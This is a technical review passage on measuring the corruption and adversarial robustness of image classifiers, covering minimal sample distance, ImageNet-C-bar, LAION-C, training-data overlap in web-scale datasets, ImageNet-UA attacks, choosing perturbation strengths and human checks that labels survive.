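The formula averages over the corruption but takes the nearest sample from the augmentations. In an invented two-dimensional example, the corruption is at (4, 0), and of 100 sampled augmentations, 99 are at (0, 3) and one is at (4, 1). The average augmentation is at (0.04, 2.98), almost 5 units from the corruption, but the nearest one is only 1 unit away. If a network can learn from that one close example, the distance to the nearest augmentation better predicts how well the network will handle the corruption.

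Mintun and colleagues found that networks can do this. They trained models on mixtures of impulse noise (scattered extreme pixels) and motion blur, then tested them on impulse noise. As the share of impulse noise in training fell, the distance between the averages grew in proportion, but the error and the MSD stayed low until the share was almost zero.

A second experiment used AugMix, an augmentation method that chains and overlays common image transformations. An ordinary training run samples about 5 million different AugMix transformations, but a fixed random set of about 1,000 gave the same accuracy on CIFAR-10-C. A set of about 100, chosen for being closest to the test corruptions, did slightly better than full AugMix. This is a problem for evaluators, because a kind of distortion can be very rare in the training data and still be familiar to the model.

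### How well the distance predicts errors

The main experiment used nine simple transformations, five geometric and four involving colour. An augmentation scheme can include or omit each one, which gives 2⁹ = 512 schemes. Mintun and colleagues trained a model with each scheme and measured its error on the 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C. The table gives the Spearman rank correlation between MSD and error for each corruption. A value of 1 would mean that the schemes rank in the same order by distance as by error. The corruptions are grouped as in Hendrycks and Dietterich, who count brightness as weather.

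| Group | Rank correlation between MSD and error |
|---|---|
| Noise | impulse 0.90, shot 0.83, Gaussian 0.76 |
| Blur | motion 0.86, defocus 0.83, zoom 0.77, glass 0.69 |
| Weather | fog 0.68, frost 0.66, snow 0.65, brightness 0.27 |
| Digital | elastic distortion 0.77, contrast 0.66, pixelation 0.35, JPEG compression 0.33 |

The correlation is above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions. The exceptions are brightness, pixelation and JPEG compression, and brightness has the lowest correlation. Mintun and colleagues suggest that the features may represent brightness poorly because it is a single statistic that varies a lot from one picture to the next. When a feature network of a different design was used, the same three corruptions had the lowest correlations, and the correlation for brightness fell to 0.08. An evaluator should therefore not rely on MSD for these three corruptions, all of which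 are common in ordinary photographs.

Some of the correlation could arise because schemes with more transformations come closer to every corruption and may also make models more robust for unrelated reasons. But this explanation does not fit the effects of individual transformations very well. Adding sideways shifts to a scheme greatly reduced its distance to motion blur but had little effect on its distance to impulse noise. Adding solarisation, which like impulse noise puts bright pixels into the picture, did the reverse.

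Published augmentation methods followed the same pattern. Patch Gaussian, which adds random noise to square patches of an image, was close to the noise corruptions. It was also close to glass blur, which shuffles neighbouring pixels and so looks like noise despite its name. Someone comparing only the names would have missed this second overlap.

### ImageNet-C-bar

If these methods do well on ImageNet-C partly because they resemble its corruptions, their advantage should shrink on corruptions less like those in ImageNet-C. Mintun and colleagues built ImageNet-C-bar to test this. They adapted 30 new corruptions from image filters and noise patterns available online, keeping only strengths at which a person could still interpret the picture. They then sampled 100,000 candidate test sets, each with ten of these corruptions.

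Mintun and colleagues considered only sets of corruptions that gave a baseline model an average error within 1% of its error on ImageNet-C. Otherwise the search would probably have selected the hardest corruptions at their greatest strengths, since heavier distortions tend to lie farther away in the feature space. For each candidate set, they measured how far its corruptions lay from their nearest neighbours in ImageNet-C. They kept the ten corruptions that contributed most to the distance. These include a checkerboard of blocked-out squares, concentric sine waves, sparkles, and refraction like light through rippling water. They fixed the selection method before looking at how any augmentation method performed.

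The next table shows the error rates on ImageNet, with gains computed against the baseline on the same test.

| Training method | Error, ImageNet-C | Error, C-bar | Gain, ImageNet-C | Gain, C-bar | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 | 65% |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4% | 55.8% | 5.7 | 1.9 | 33% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 | 60% |
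| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 | 13% |
| ANT (learned noise) | 48.8% | 53.9% | 9.3 | 3.8 | 41% |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | 11.5 | 6.7 | 58% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 | 55% |

On ImageNet-C, Patch Gaussian and AugMix are practically tied. On ImageNet-C-bar, Patch Gaussian has the highest error of the seven methods and keeps an eighth of its gain, while AugMix keeps more than half. A buyer who compared the two on ImageNet-C alone would have had no reason to prefer AugMix. (The ANT and DeepAugment rows come from models that other groups trained with different settings, so their gains may not be due to augmentation alone.)

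Even the remaining gains depend on which corruptions are in the set. Without blue noise and the checkerboard, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian have errors of 57.3% and 57.2%, compared with 57.4% for the baseline. DeepAugment with AugMix lowers the error by 31 points on one of the new corruptions, a pattern of a single spatial frequency, but by only about two points on inverse sparkles.

ImageNet-C-bar might be harder than ImageNet-C for good models in general, even though the two are equally hard for the baseline. To check this, Mintun and colleagues tested five models whose robustness comes mainly from other sources, such as a different architecture or more training data. Three had lower error on ImageNet-C-bar than on ImageNet-C, by 2.3 to 3.4 points. One was practically unchanged, and the last was 1.1 points worse. Since these models did not consistently do worse, the resemblance between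 the augmentations and ImageNet-C is the better explanation for the losses in the table.

Even when a training augmentation looks very different from the test corruptions, its gain may not carry over to other tests. Stylized-ImageNet, which repaints training pictures in the styles of artworks, looks unlike any of the corruptions but still lost two-thirds of its gain on the new set. Mintun and colleagues suspect that it mostly helps with fine-grained distortions, which are less common in that set.

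Mintun and colleagues emphasise that some of the robustness did generalise. Every method in the table beats the baseline on the new corruptions. Training on one simple transformation can protect a model against many similar but more complicated ones, and adding dissimilar transformations to a scheme usually does little harm. They therefore expect broad schemes to hold up better on unknown corruptions than narrow ones.

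*Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) reports results on the original and C-bar corruption benchmarks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. It excludes the noise types in both benchmarks from the noise it adds during training. Reporting both results lets readers see how much of a gain on the original corruptions carries over to the C-bar ones. But the C-bar corruptions have been public since 2021, so a developer may have trained on them too, deliberately or not.

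### Web photographs already contain the test corruptions

Mintun and colleagues knew what the models in their experiments had trained on, but researchers seldom know this about models pretrained on web data. LAION-400M, an open collection of about 400 million images with captions, consists of whatever its builders could scrape. People upload blurred snapshots, grainy night scenes and pictures of fog, and websites compress them to save space. If only one image in 10,000 had motion blur, the collection would contain about 40,000 such images, and the experiments with rare augmentations suggest that a model could learn from them.

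In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched the collection for the names of ImageNet-C corruptions and related terms, and easily found matching images for all four groups of corruptions. They argue that a model trained on such data can do well on ImageNet-C without generalising to anything new.

Finding blurred images in a training set does not show how much they helped the model. One way to investigate this is to train models on generated images, which should contain fewer accidental defects. In *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?*, Singh, Navaratnam and colleagues (2024) found that such models were much weaker on common corruptions than models trained on real images. They attribute this to real datasets already including the corruptions. However, the models trained on generated images were also generally weaker under adversarial attack with a budget of 1/255, and web photographs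 don't come with adversarial perturbations, so some of their weakness on corruptions may have a more general cause.

Two studies of CLIP test the effect of overlap more directly, though for artistic style rather than corruptions. CLIP learns to match images with their captions and can classify a picture by finding the class name that fits it best. It does well on sketches and paintings of objects, which models trained only on ImageNet photographs had not seen in training.

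In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found the closest training image for each test image by comparing their CLIP features. CLIP was more accurate on test images that had a closer match. It classified 35% of the sketches correctly when the closest training image had a similarity of 0.38, and up to 69% when the training data contained a duplicate. They then removed every training image that was more similar to a test image than anything in ImageNet was, and retrained CLIP. Its accuracy fell only slightly, which seemed to show that it hadn't relied on overlap.

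A year later, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, showed that the earlier filter had left millions of other sketches and paintings in the training data. At least 6.4% of the remaining images were renditions, such as drawings and paintings. This time they trained a classifier to tell photographs from renditions, used it to remove the whole category, and trained CLIP on 57 million photographs. For comparison, they trained another CLIP model on an equally large random sample of the web images.

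| Training images (57 million each) | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

The same classifier had removed images of the wrong kind from the test sets used for these scores. When CLIP was trained without renditions, its accuracy on renditions was less than half as high, while its accuracy on photographs was slightly better. Removing only near-copies of the test images from the training data was not enough to reveal this dependence. Similarly, leaving motion blur out of the augmentations did not make it new to the model.

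Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues expect their conclusion to hold for other kinds of image, but they did not test corruptions. Repeating the experiment for blur would be harder, because blur varies by degree and someone would have to decide how sharp a photograph must be to stay in the training set. Until someone runs that experiment, a web-trained model's high score on ImageNet-C should count as evidence that it handles the benchmark's corruptions, but not new ones.

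### LAION-C

Li, Klein and colleagues invented distortions so artificial that they should be rare even on the web. LAION-C applies six of them, at five strengths each, to 4,368 ImageNet photographs sorted into 16 broad classes such as dog, boat and chair. The team tested 58 models and 19 people. Each person saw 600 distorted pictures for 2.5 seconds apiece and had two seconds to pick a class.

The table below shows results for a large vision transformer, pretrained on two billion LAION images, before and after fine-tuning on about 336,000 training images with the same distortions. Results are averaged over the five strengths. Guessing would give 6.25%.

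| Distortion | Effect on the picture | Model before | Model after | Best person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | replaces each tile with another picture of similar colour | 45.2% | 80.6% | 58.0% |
| Vertical lines | redraws the picture in short vertical strokes | 51.2% | 93.6% | 55.3% |
| Glitched | shifts regions sideways and separates the colour channels | 69.8% | 96.8% | 78.7% |
| Luminance checkerboard | changes the brightness of squares in a 14 × 14 grid | 88.2% | 97.8% | 63.4% |
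| Geometric shapes | covers the picture with 150 to 1,000 shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% | 40.4% |
| Stickers | pastes on 100 to 1,200 small patches of other pictures | 24.6% | 67.4% | 35.7% |

The best model overall, EVA-G, averages 67.5%, compared with 55.2% for the best person and 19.9% for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The two models are less than nine points apart on undistorted ImageNet.

Published LAION-C scores for models newer than these are hard to find. The most recent commercial models in Li, Klein and colleagues' results are GPT-4o at 54.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 50.2%, both from 2024. *Back to Source* (2026) applies the distortions to further datasets, but it studies models that adapt during testing. The distortions and the code are now public, so the training data of a model trained after their release may also include these distortions.

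### Difficulty is weak evidence of novelty

Li, Klein and colleagues give three reasons to think LAION-C is more novel than ImageNet-C for web-trained models. Besides the search for matching images, they point out that LAION-C is much harder for models, and they measure its distance from LAION.

The argument from difficulty has a flaw. A picture can be hard because the model has never seen anything like it or because the distortion has destroyed the information needed to classify it. The stickers cover about 66% of the object at the lightest setting and about 92% at the heaviest, and training on more stickers can't restore what is underneath. It's also debatable whether such a distortion still counts as a perturbation in the sense used so far, since even a person may be unable to tell the correct label.

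The difficulty was also partly a design choice. Li, Klein and colleagues selected distortions that challenged models in early tests, then tuned the heaviest level until either people or a reference model did no better than guessing. Because they made the test hard on purpose, its difficulty isn't independent evidence that it is new. Mintun and colleagues avoided this problem by holding difficulty fixed while they increased the distance.

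The fine-tuning results are more helpful because they roughly indicate how much usable information is left. With the heaviest vertical lines, fine-tuning took the model from 19.4% to 90.0%, so most of the information was still there and the model had not learned to use it. With the heaviest mosaic, it went from 14.7% to only 47.7%, so lost information may account for much of the remaining error. Stickers also stayed difficult. However, Li, Klein and colleagues' detailed figures for stickers and shapes don't match their averages, which makes those two rows less reliable. Even a large gain from fine-tuning doesn't prove that the distortion was absent from pretraining, since pretraining may have included a few examples that the model learned badly.

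Their third piece of evidence is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the averages and the spread of image features in two collections. The FID from LAION is about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C, which supports the claim that LAION-C is less typical of web images than ImageNet-C. But FID, like the distance between averages that Mintun and colleagues rejected, mostly reflects what is common in each collection. A few thousand mosaic posters among 400 million images would hardly change it, yet they might be enough to make mosaics familiar. A search for the nearest training images, as in the CLIP studies, would be a better test.

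### Artificial distortions and real conditions

No camera produces a luminance checkerboard, so a low score on one may not matter in practice. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) studied whether synthetic distortions can stand in for real conditions for models that label every pixel of a street scene. They tested models trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs, on the 15 usual synthetic corruptions at medium strength and on real photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow.

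Models that did better on average on the synthetic corruptions also tended to do better in the real conditions, with a correlation of 0.76. For individual conditions, the correlation was 0.87 between synthetic and real snow, but 0.35 between synthetic and real fog and 0.27 between changes in brightness and real night scenes. Synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did, with a correlation of 0.68. An average over many corruptions is therefore a reasonable way to compare models, but a corruption's name does not reliably show which real condition it represents. The correlations also don't show how much accuracy a model will lose on a real foggy road.

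These were ordinary corruptions, designed to look like real ones, so the results may not hold for LAION-C, where the available evidence is indirect. Across 40 models that score at least 60% on ImageNet-C, rankings on ImageNet-C and LAION-C have a Kendall correlation of 0.66, so the two benchmarks put about 83% of pairs of models in the same order (ignoring ties). They order the other 17% differently, and neither benchmark shows which model in those pairs would do better outdoors.

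A test of generalisation should use distortions far from the training data, while a forecast of performance should use distortions close to the conditions of use, many of which are already in a web-trained model's training data. It therefore makes sense to run both tests and report them separately. LAION-C can reveal that a model depends on familiar distortions, but the score shouldn't be read as a prediction of how the model will perform on images from a camera in the rain. For forecasting performance, *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) presents DeepBench, which uses a language model to propose realistic corruptions for a given field of use. The robustness of CLIP-like models varied substantially across six fields.

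### When the training data are undisclosed

An evaluator who can't inspect the training data can still narrow down what the model has met.

1. List everything the developer has disclosed, including the source of any pretrained weights, the augmentations at each stage and the date when data collection ended. If the model trained on web images, assume it has met every common corruption. If it finished training after a benchmark came out, assume it may have met that too.

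2. Search an open web collection such as LAION for each planned test distortion, by name and by nearest neighbours in a feature space. A match suggests that the model has probably met something similar. Finding no match is weaker evidence, because the undisclosed data may be different. For known augmentations, compute the MSD to each test distortion, except where the measure is known to work badly.

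3. Take a reference model with known training data, and adjust a familiar distortion and an unfamiliar one until it makes equally many errors on both. Then test the undisclosed model. Suppose the reference model has 40% error on each, and the undisclosed model has 10% on blur and 30% on the new distortion. It has gained 30 points on one and 10 on the other, which is what prior exposure to blur would produce. A difference in architecture could have the same effect, so several reference models are better than one.

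4. Check that the new distortion leaves enough information to classify the picture, by showing examples to people or by fine-tuning an open model on it. Reduce the strength if both do badly.

5. Describe each distortion in the results as "known to be in training", "probably in training" or "no sign of exposure found". The word "unseen" requires access to the training data.

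## Choosing nearby perturbations and setting their strength

After listing the perturbations the model has already seen, the evaluator can choose ones it probably hasn't. It makes sense to start with those that change the original test least. Raising the perturbation budget changes only one number, while switching to adversarial snow replaces the whole procedure for distorting an image. This order helps in building the test but does not predict the results, since a model can fail at an early step and do well at a later one.

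### From a larger budget to adversarial snow

The smallest change is to keep the norm and raise the budget. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) strengthen CIFAR-10 attacks this way in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, going from 8/255 to 12/255 in L∞ and from 0.5 to 1 in L2. The attack software stays the same and the new set Δ′ contains the old set Δ, so the measured drop in accuracy is exactly the drop from Δ to Δ′. This test shows whether accuracy declines gradually or collapses beyond the trained budget. Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) argue in *MultiRobustBench* that a model trained on L2 perturbations up to 0.50 should do about as well at 0.51. Accuracy can collapse at slightly larger budgets, however. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) mention in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*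 a model of handwritten digits that was trained with an L∞ budget of 0.3 and has very little robustness at 0.4.

Changing the norm tests whether a model that resists many small changes also resists a few large ones, or the reverse. This is almost as easy, although Scionis and colleagues' comparison showed that AutoAttack needs to be supplemented with a stronger attack here. Li and colleagues include both a larger budget and another norm in OODRobustBench. For CIFAR-10 models trained in L∞, a linear fit to the original scores explains 98% of the variation in scores on these two shifts, but only 62% under warps, colour changes and two perceptual attacks, which limit the perturbation by a network's estimate of how different two pictures look to a person. So testing with a larger budget or another norm shows how much accuracy each model loses but seldom changes the ranking. To find differences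 between models that the original score doesn't show, an evaluator has to use perturbations less like those used in training.

A third option is to keep the Lp perturbation but move or filter it before adding it to the image:

x′ = x + T(δ), with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

The attack should search for the δ that does the most damage after the transformation T. Transforming a finished perturbation, as Amerehi and Healy did with FGSM, usually just weakens it. Some transformations, such as a one-pixel shift with wrap-around or a blur that averages neighbouring values of δ, never take δ outside the L∞ ball. Any failure they cause is one that the original test missed, so they are useful for checking the original attack, but they don't measure generalisation.

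Combining two changes takes the image outside the ball. Tramèr and colleagues, for example, slightly rotate and shift a whole digit, then add L∞ noise. This tests whether a model that tolerates each change separately can handle both at once, which matters because real pictures are seldom perfectly aligned. Dai and colleagues leave rotations and whole-image hue shifts out of their 2023 benchmark because they consider them weaker than attacks that optimise over individual pixels. An attacker chooses one number to rotate an image but two numbers per pixel to warp it.

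Spatial warps and colour changes alter an image without adding a noise pattern. StAdv, a standard warping attack, moves pixels by small amounts, and ReColor changes the colours. These changes can be hard to see even when their Lp norm is large, so they test whether the model has learned to tolerate small changes in appearance or only small changes in pixel values.

The farthest step is to make common corruptions adversarial. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduces versions of fog, snow and JPEG compression that an attack can optimise. The snow attack adjusts the intensity and direction of the flakes. In the paper's examples, the flakes became fainter during the search, so light snow in particular places did more harm than heavy random snowfall. The JPEG attack changes the format's stored frequency values instead of changing the pixels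 directly.

A failure under adversarial fog shows that a harmful pattern of fog exists, but not that a driver will ever encounter it, because real weather isn't optimized to cause errors. These attacks are worth including because they differ greatly from Lp noise and can expose weaknesses that random corruptions rarely reveal.

### How the ImageNet-UA attacks work

Kang and colleagues released their attacks as a test called ImageNet-UA. Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, in the 2023 revision of the same paper, describe a construction that all the newer attacks share. It starts with a distortion program A, which takes an image x and a list of hidden variables δ:

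x′ = A(x, δ), with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

Here ε limits the hidden variables, not the change in the pixels. The program has to be differentiable, meaning that one can compute how a small change in each hidden variable affects the picture and, in turn, the model's loss. PGD can then search the hidden variables the same way it searches pixel values in an ordinary attack.

In the Elastic attack, which adapts StAdv to larger images, the hidden variables form a field W with two numbers for each pixel, one for vertical and one for horizontal movement. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 100,352 of them. The 2019 version works as follows:

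1. Start from a field W in which no number is larger than ε.
2. Smooth W with a Gaussian filter to get V, so that neighbouring pixels move together.
3. Give each pixel (i, j) the value that the original image has at (i, j) + V(i, j), interpolating between pixels where necessary.
4. Run the model on the warped image, compute the gradient of its loss with respect to W, take a step and cut back any number that exceeds ε. Then return to step 2.

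Suppose a pixel has the value 0.2, its right-hand neighbour has 0.6, and V points a quarter of a pixel to the right. The new value is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.3. This change of 0.1 is more than three times an L∞ budget of 8/255, although nothing has moved by more than a quarter of a pixel. Each further tenth of a pixel adds 0.04, and PGD uses this rate to convert a gradient for the pixel value into a gradient for the movement. Where neighbouring pixels are equal, moving them has no effect, so the attack mainly changes edges and texture.

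The Wood attack works the same way but with a different program. It overlays rings like those in a plank, drawn with the function sin(√(x² + y²)), where x and y are coordinates in the picture. The hidden variables bend the rings by changing the coordinates passed to the function.

The search method greatly affects the measured accuracy. Kaufmann and colleagues compared the gradient search with a random search that used 1,000 forward passes per image. Average accuracy was 74.1% under the random search and 7.2% under the gradient search.

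Plain PGD can still be too weak. Kaufmann and colleagues tested DINOv2, a large model without adversarial training, under ordinary L∞ attacks. PGD left 16.7% accuracy at 2/255 and 14.4% at 8/255, and such a small drop under a much larger budget suggests that the attack is failing. The first two attacks in AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 0.0% at both budgets. The ImageNet-UA attacks also rely on PGD, so a high score on them for a model like DINOv2 needs the same checks as an L∞ score.

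#### From six attacks to nineteen

In their 2019 test, Kang and colleagues assumed that developers would train on L∞ or L2 and held back six other attacks: L1 (which limits the total size of the changes to the pixel values), Elastic, JPEG, Fog, Snow and Gabor (which covers the picture with striped noise). Four of the six were new. The researchers ran the test on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, because adversarial training on the full dataset would have taken too much compute.

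By 2023 the repository held nineteen attacks, none of them in an Lp norm on pixels, and the test covered the full ImageNet. Eight of them form the core test:

- Elastic, JPEG, Snow and Gabor, all from 2019
- Wood
- Glitch, which greys the image, cuts it into horizontal bars and shifts the colour channels within each
- Kaleidoscope, which overlays coloured polygons
- Pixel, which averages the colours within blocks

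Kaufmann and colleagues chose the core perturbations for their diversity and their effectiveness against models of different sizes. They dropped L1 and moved Fog to the other eleven, which include motion blur, whirlpool-like warping and grey prison bars. Developers may use those eleven to tune a defence without touching the core test, but doing so makes the core less of a surprise. For example, Whirlpool and Elastic both warp the image, so a developer who tunes on Whirlpool has already practised on something like Elastic. The minimal sample distance from the previous section can help to find such pairs, as can looking at the pictures.

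### Why one strength is not enough

Every attack on the list needs a value for ε, and a badly chosen value can reverse the conclusion. Kang and colleagues trained a network on ImageNet-100 against L2 perturbations of up to 9,600 on the 0–255 pixel scale, or about 38 on the 0–1 scale. The network appeared robust to small Elastic distortions, but under large ones its accuracy fell far below its accuracy under L2 attacks, so its robustness had not carried over.

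The ranking of models can also change with the strength of the shift. *CNS-Bench* (2025) applies shifts such as snow or a painting style at gradually increasing scales. A vision transformer did better than the other models under a weak painting style and worse under a strong one, while under a cartoon style the ranking stayed the same at every scale. Failures under snow accumulated gradually, but most failures under the cartoon style came at a scale of around 1.5. An evaluator who tested the cartoon style only at 1.0 and 2.0 would see a large drop without learning where between them it happened.

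Averaging results across several strengths can also hide this. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think under Different Degrees* (2023) points out that Hendrycks and Dietterich did not analyse ImageNet-C's five severity levels separately.

### The 2019 rule for choosing sizes

Kang and colleagues set the range for each attack with models adversarially trained on that same attack.

- The smallest size is the largest ε at which such a model still does about as well as an ordinary model on clean images. On ImageNet-100 this meant within 3 points of 87%.
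- The largest size is the smallest ε that either pushes such a model below 25% or produces pictures that confuse people.

An attack below the lower limit is too weak to separate good defences from bad ones, while one above the upper limit defeats even a defence built for it or puts the label in doubt.

They repeatedly doubled ε between the limits. To measure how difficult an attack was at each size, they recorded the best accuracy of any model trained on that attack. They then chose the six sizes whose best accuracies had the smallest total difference from those for L∞ attacks at 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 (divided by 255). Gabor, for example, had ten candidate sizes from 6.25 to 3,200, which allow 210 sets of six. The table gives the best accuracy at each chosen size for five of the attacks.

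| Size | L∞ | Gabor | Elastic | Snow | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 84.6% at 1/255 | 84.0% at 6.25 | 85.9% at 0.25 | 84.0% at 0.0625 | 85.8% at 128 |
| Second | 82.1% at 2/255 | 79.8% at 12.5 | 83.2% at 0.5 | 81.1% at 0.125 | 83.8% at 256 |
| Third | 76.2% at 4/255 | 79.8% at 25 | 78.1% at 2 | 77.7% at 0.25 | 79.0% at 512 |
| Fourth | 66.9% at 8/255 | 66.2% at 400 | 75.6% at 4 | 65.6% at 2 | 68.4% at 2,048 |
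| Fifth | 40.1% at 16/255 | 44.7% at 800 | 57.0% at 8 | 59.5% at 4 | 67.9% at 4,096 |
| Largest | 12.9% at 32/255 | 14.6% at 1,600 | 22.5% at 16 | 41.2% at 8 | 64.7% at 8,192 |

Matching keeps an attack from looking strong or weak just because its sizes cluster at one end of the range. It worked well for Gabor, whose accuracies differ from the L∞ ones by a total of 13.5 points, but Fog's differ by about 87 points, nearly all at the two largest sizes. At the largest size, training on Fog gives 64.7% accuracy, while training on L∞ gives 12.9%. A raw accuracy of 50% at that size would therefore be excellent under L∞ but mediocre under Fog. The 2019 scoring formula corrects for this by dividing by the accuracies in the table.

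Calibration takes a lot of compute because it requires a series of adversarially trained models for every attack. Using the published sizes takes only six evaluations per attack and no training. For a new attack, researchers can reduce the compute by training at three or four sizes and looking for the region where accuracy falls most steeply.

The 2023 revision by Kaufmann and colleagues uses three strengths per attack (0.03, 0.05 and 0.1 for Wood), but its main score uses only the middle one. Anyone who relies on that score should also look at the published results for low and high strength. Bounds are not interchangeable between the versions. For example, 0.25 means different things for Elastic in the two papers, because Kang and colleagues limited the largest movement of any pixel, while Kaufmann and colleagues list an L2 limit.

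### Checking that the label survives

If a perturbation is too strong, the picture no longer shows its class recognizably, and a wrong answer is not evidence that the model lacks robustness. Kaufmann and colleagues checked their middle strength by paying people to classify the attacked pictures. Four people saw each picture and either chose a class from a list or marked the picture as too corrupted. The majority answer was correct for 95.4% of clean pictures and, on average, 91.2% of attacked ones. Accuracy was between 90.0% and 93.4% for seven of the eight attacks, but 80.2% for Glitch. People marked 16.0% of the Glitch pictures as corrupted or ambiguous, so a model's errors under Glitch are partly due to missing information.

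These averages may not hold for every model. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, cite evidence that attacks on robust networks produce images that fool people more easily. To fool such a network, an attack often has to make the image look like something else. In their own small study, AutoAttack targeted their best CIFAR-10 model at the standard budget of 8/255, and the original label no longer fitted about 10% of the resulting images. We should expect at least as many at 12/255. Tramèr and colleagues cite CIFAR-10 studies in which L∞ changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people and changes of 32/255 could turn one class into another. Budgets of that size are too large for a test of nearby perturbations.

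The human check should therefore use pictures perturbed to fool the model being tested, mixed with clean ones. Suppose the model fails on 200 of 500 attacked pictures, and most viewers can't see the original class in 30 of those 200. The evaluator should exclude those 30 failures and report that number.

This check rarely finds undeserved successes, in which the model keeps its old answer although the true class has changed, because ordinary attacks are designed to change the answer. Tramèr and colleagues searched directly for such cases using MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For each digit, they slightly rotated and shifted the training images of other classes and picked the closest match. They then made the digit as similar to that match as the L∞ budget allowed. They also edited 50 digits by hand within the same limits. Forty people labelled the results, and a change counted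 if at least 70% agreed on a new class.

| L∞ budget | Label changed, automatic search | Label changed, edited by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

One model they tested came with a proof that it keeps the correct label on at least 87% of test digits under any L∞ change of up to 0.4. On the hand-edited digits, it agreed with people only 12% of the time. The proof is valid, but the edits made the original label wrong for many of these pictures. Training against larger perturbations made the problem worse, and every robust model did worse than an undefended one on the hand-edited digits.

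The budgets on MNIST are unusually large, and 0.4 is close to 0.5, which is enough to turn any picture uniform grey. The effect should be smaller at 8/255, though Bartoldson and colleagues' result suggests that it isn't zero.

### Measuring the threat to the label instead of the size

In *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) try to avoid the problem by replacing the norm. They start from a photograph of a rose hip and distortions of it that all have an L∞ norm of 240/255. The photograph still shows a rose hip after noise, motion blur or stronger colours are applied, but not after it is changed towards a picture of another class. Because the norms are equal, no L∞ budget can allow the harmless distortions and exclude the last one.

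Their measure, Projected Displacement, depends on the direction of the change. For an image x, they take training images x̃ from all the other classes and treat the direction u from x to each x̃ as unsafe. The threat of a perturbation δ is

d(x, δ) = max over x̃ of max(⟨δ, u⟩, 0) / (½ · ‖x̃ − x‖₂)

where ⟨δ, u⟩ is the distance that δ travels in the direction u. A threat of 1 means that δ has gone halfway to an image of another class. In a two-pixel example, let x be at (0, 0) and the only image of another class at (4, 0). The perturbation (3, 0) has a threat of 3/2 = 1.5 and is unsafe. The perturbation (0, 3) is just as long but has a threat of 0.

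On ImageNet, Muthukumar and colleagues used 50 training images per class and applied 150 corruptions to 5,000 pictures. They used the differences between pictures of different classes as examples of unsafe changes. Any L∞ limit strict enough to exclude the unsafe changes also excluded many harmless corruptions. Projected Displacement could separate most of the harmless corruptions from the unsafe changes, and so could DreamSim, a perceptual distance based on a neural network.

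The comparison is easier for the new measure than a real attack would be, because replacing one whole photograph with another is the kind of change it is meant to detect. Small local edits are harder to detect. Tramèr and colleagues show a picture in which a strawberry has replaced a hermit crab, an edit with an L2 size of 22. Two unrelated photographs of 224 by 224 pixels whose values typically differ by 0.3 are about 116 apart, so halfway is 58. An edit of size 22 can't move the image more than 22 in any direction, so its threat is at most 22/58, or about 0.38. By this estimate, the measure would class the strawberry edit as safe.

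Muthukumar and colleagues also rescored robust ImageNet models at 16/255, keeping only perturbations that the new measure permits. The best model's score rose from 25% to 32%, and that of another, XCiT-L12, rose from 4% to 17%. Part of the rise may come from a weaker attack, because they ran AutoAttack in the full L∞ ball and then moved each perturbation into the smaller set. They acknowledge that an attack designed for the new set would often find more failures. For now, Projected Displacement is more useful for sorting candidate perturbations than for replacing human checks.

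### Does "nearby" have a meaning?

The choice of nearby perturbations is arbitrary, because two attacks can be close by one measure and far apart by another. A developer can therefore call a test close or too distant depending on whether it suits them.

Pixel distance is the easiest measure to check because anyone with the two images can compute it without a model. But by this measure, a photograph shifted by one pixel is far from the original, and the strawberry edit is the same distance from its original as a copy with random noise that nobody would notice.

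Perceptual distance handles shifts and blurs better. DreamSim, for instance, was trained on a large set of human judgements about which pictures look alike. But a neural network computes this distance, and attackers can fool it as they can other networks. An attack could find a picture that looks very different to a person but has a small measured distance. Keeping a perturbation within a perceptual limit is also computationally harder, because the set of permitted pictures has an irregular shape.

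We can't expect any distance to settle completely which perturbations count as nearby. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a distance that always places images of the same class closer together than images of different classes is as hard as building a perfect classifier. With such a distance and one labelled example of each class, we could classify any image by finding the nearest example.

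A third definition uses difficulty. In the 2023 benchmark, Dai and colleagues suggest measuring the strength of an attack P by the lowest error that any model h can reach under it:

s(P) = min over h of error(h, P)

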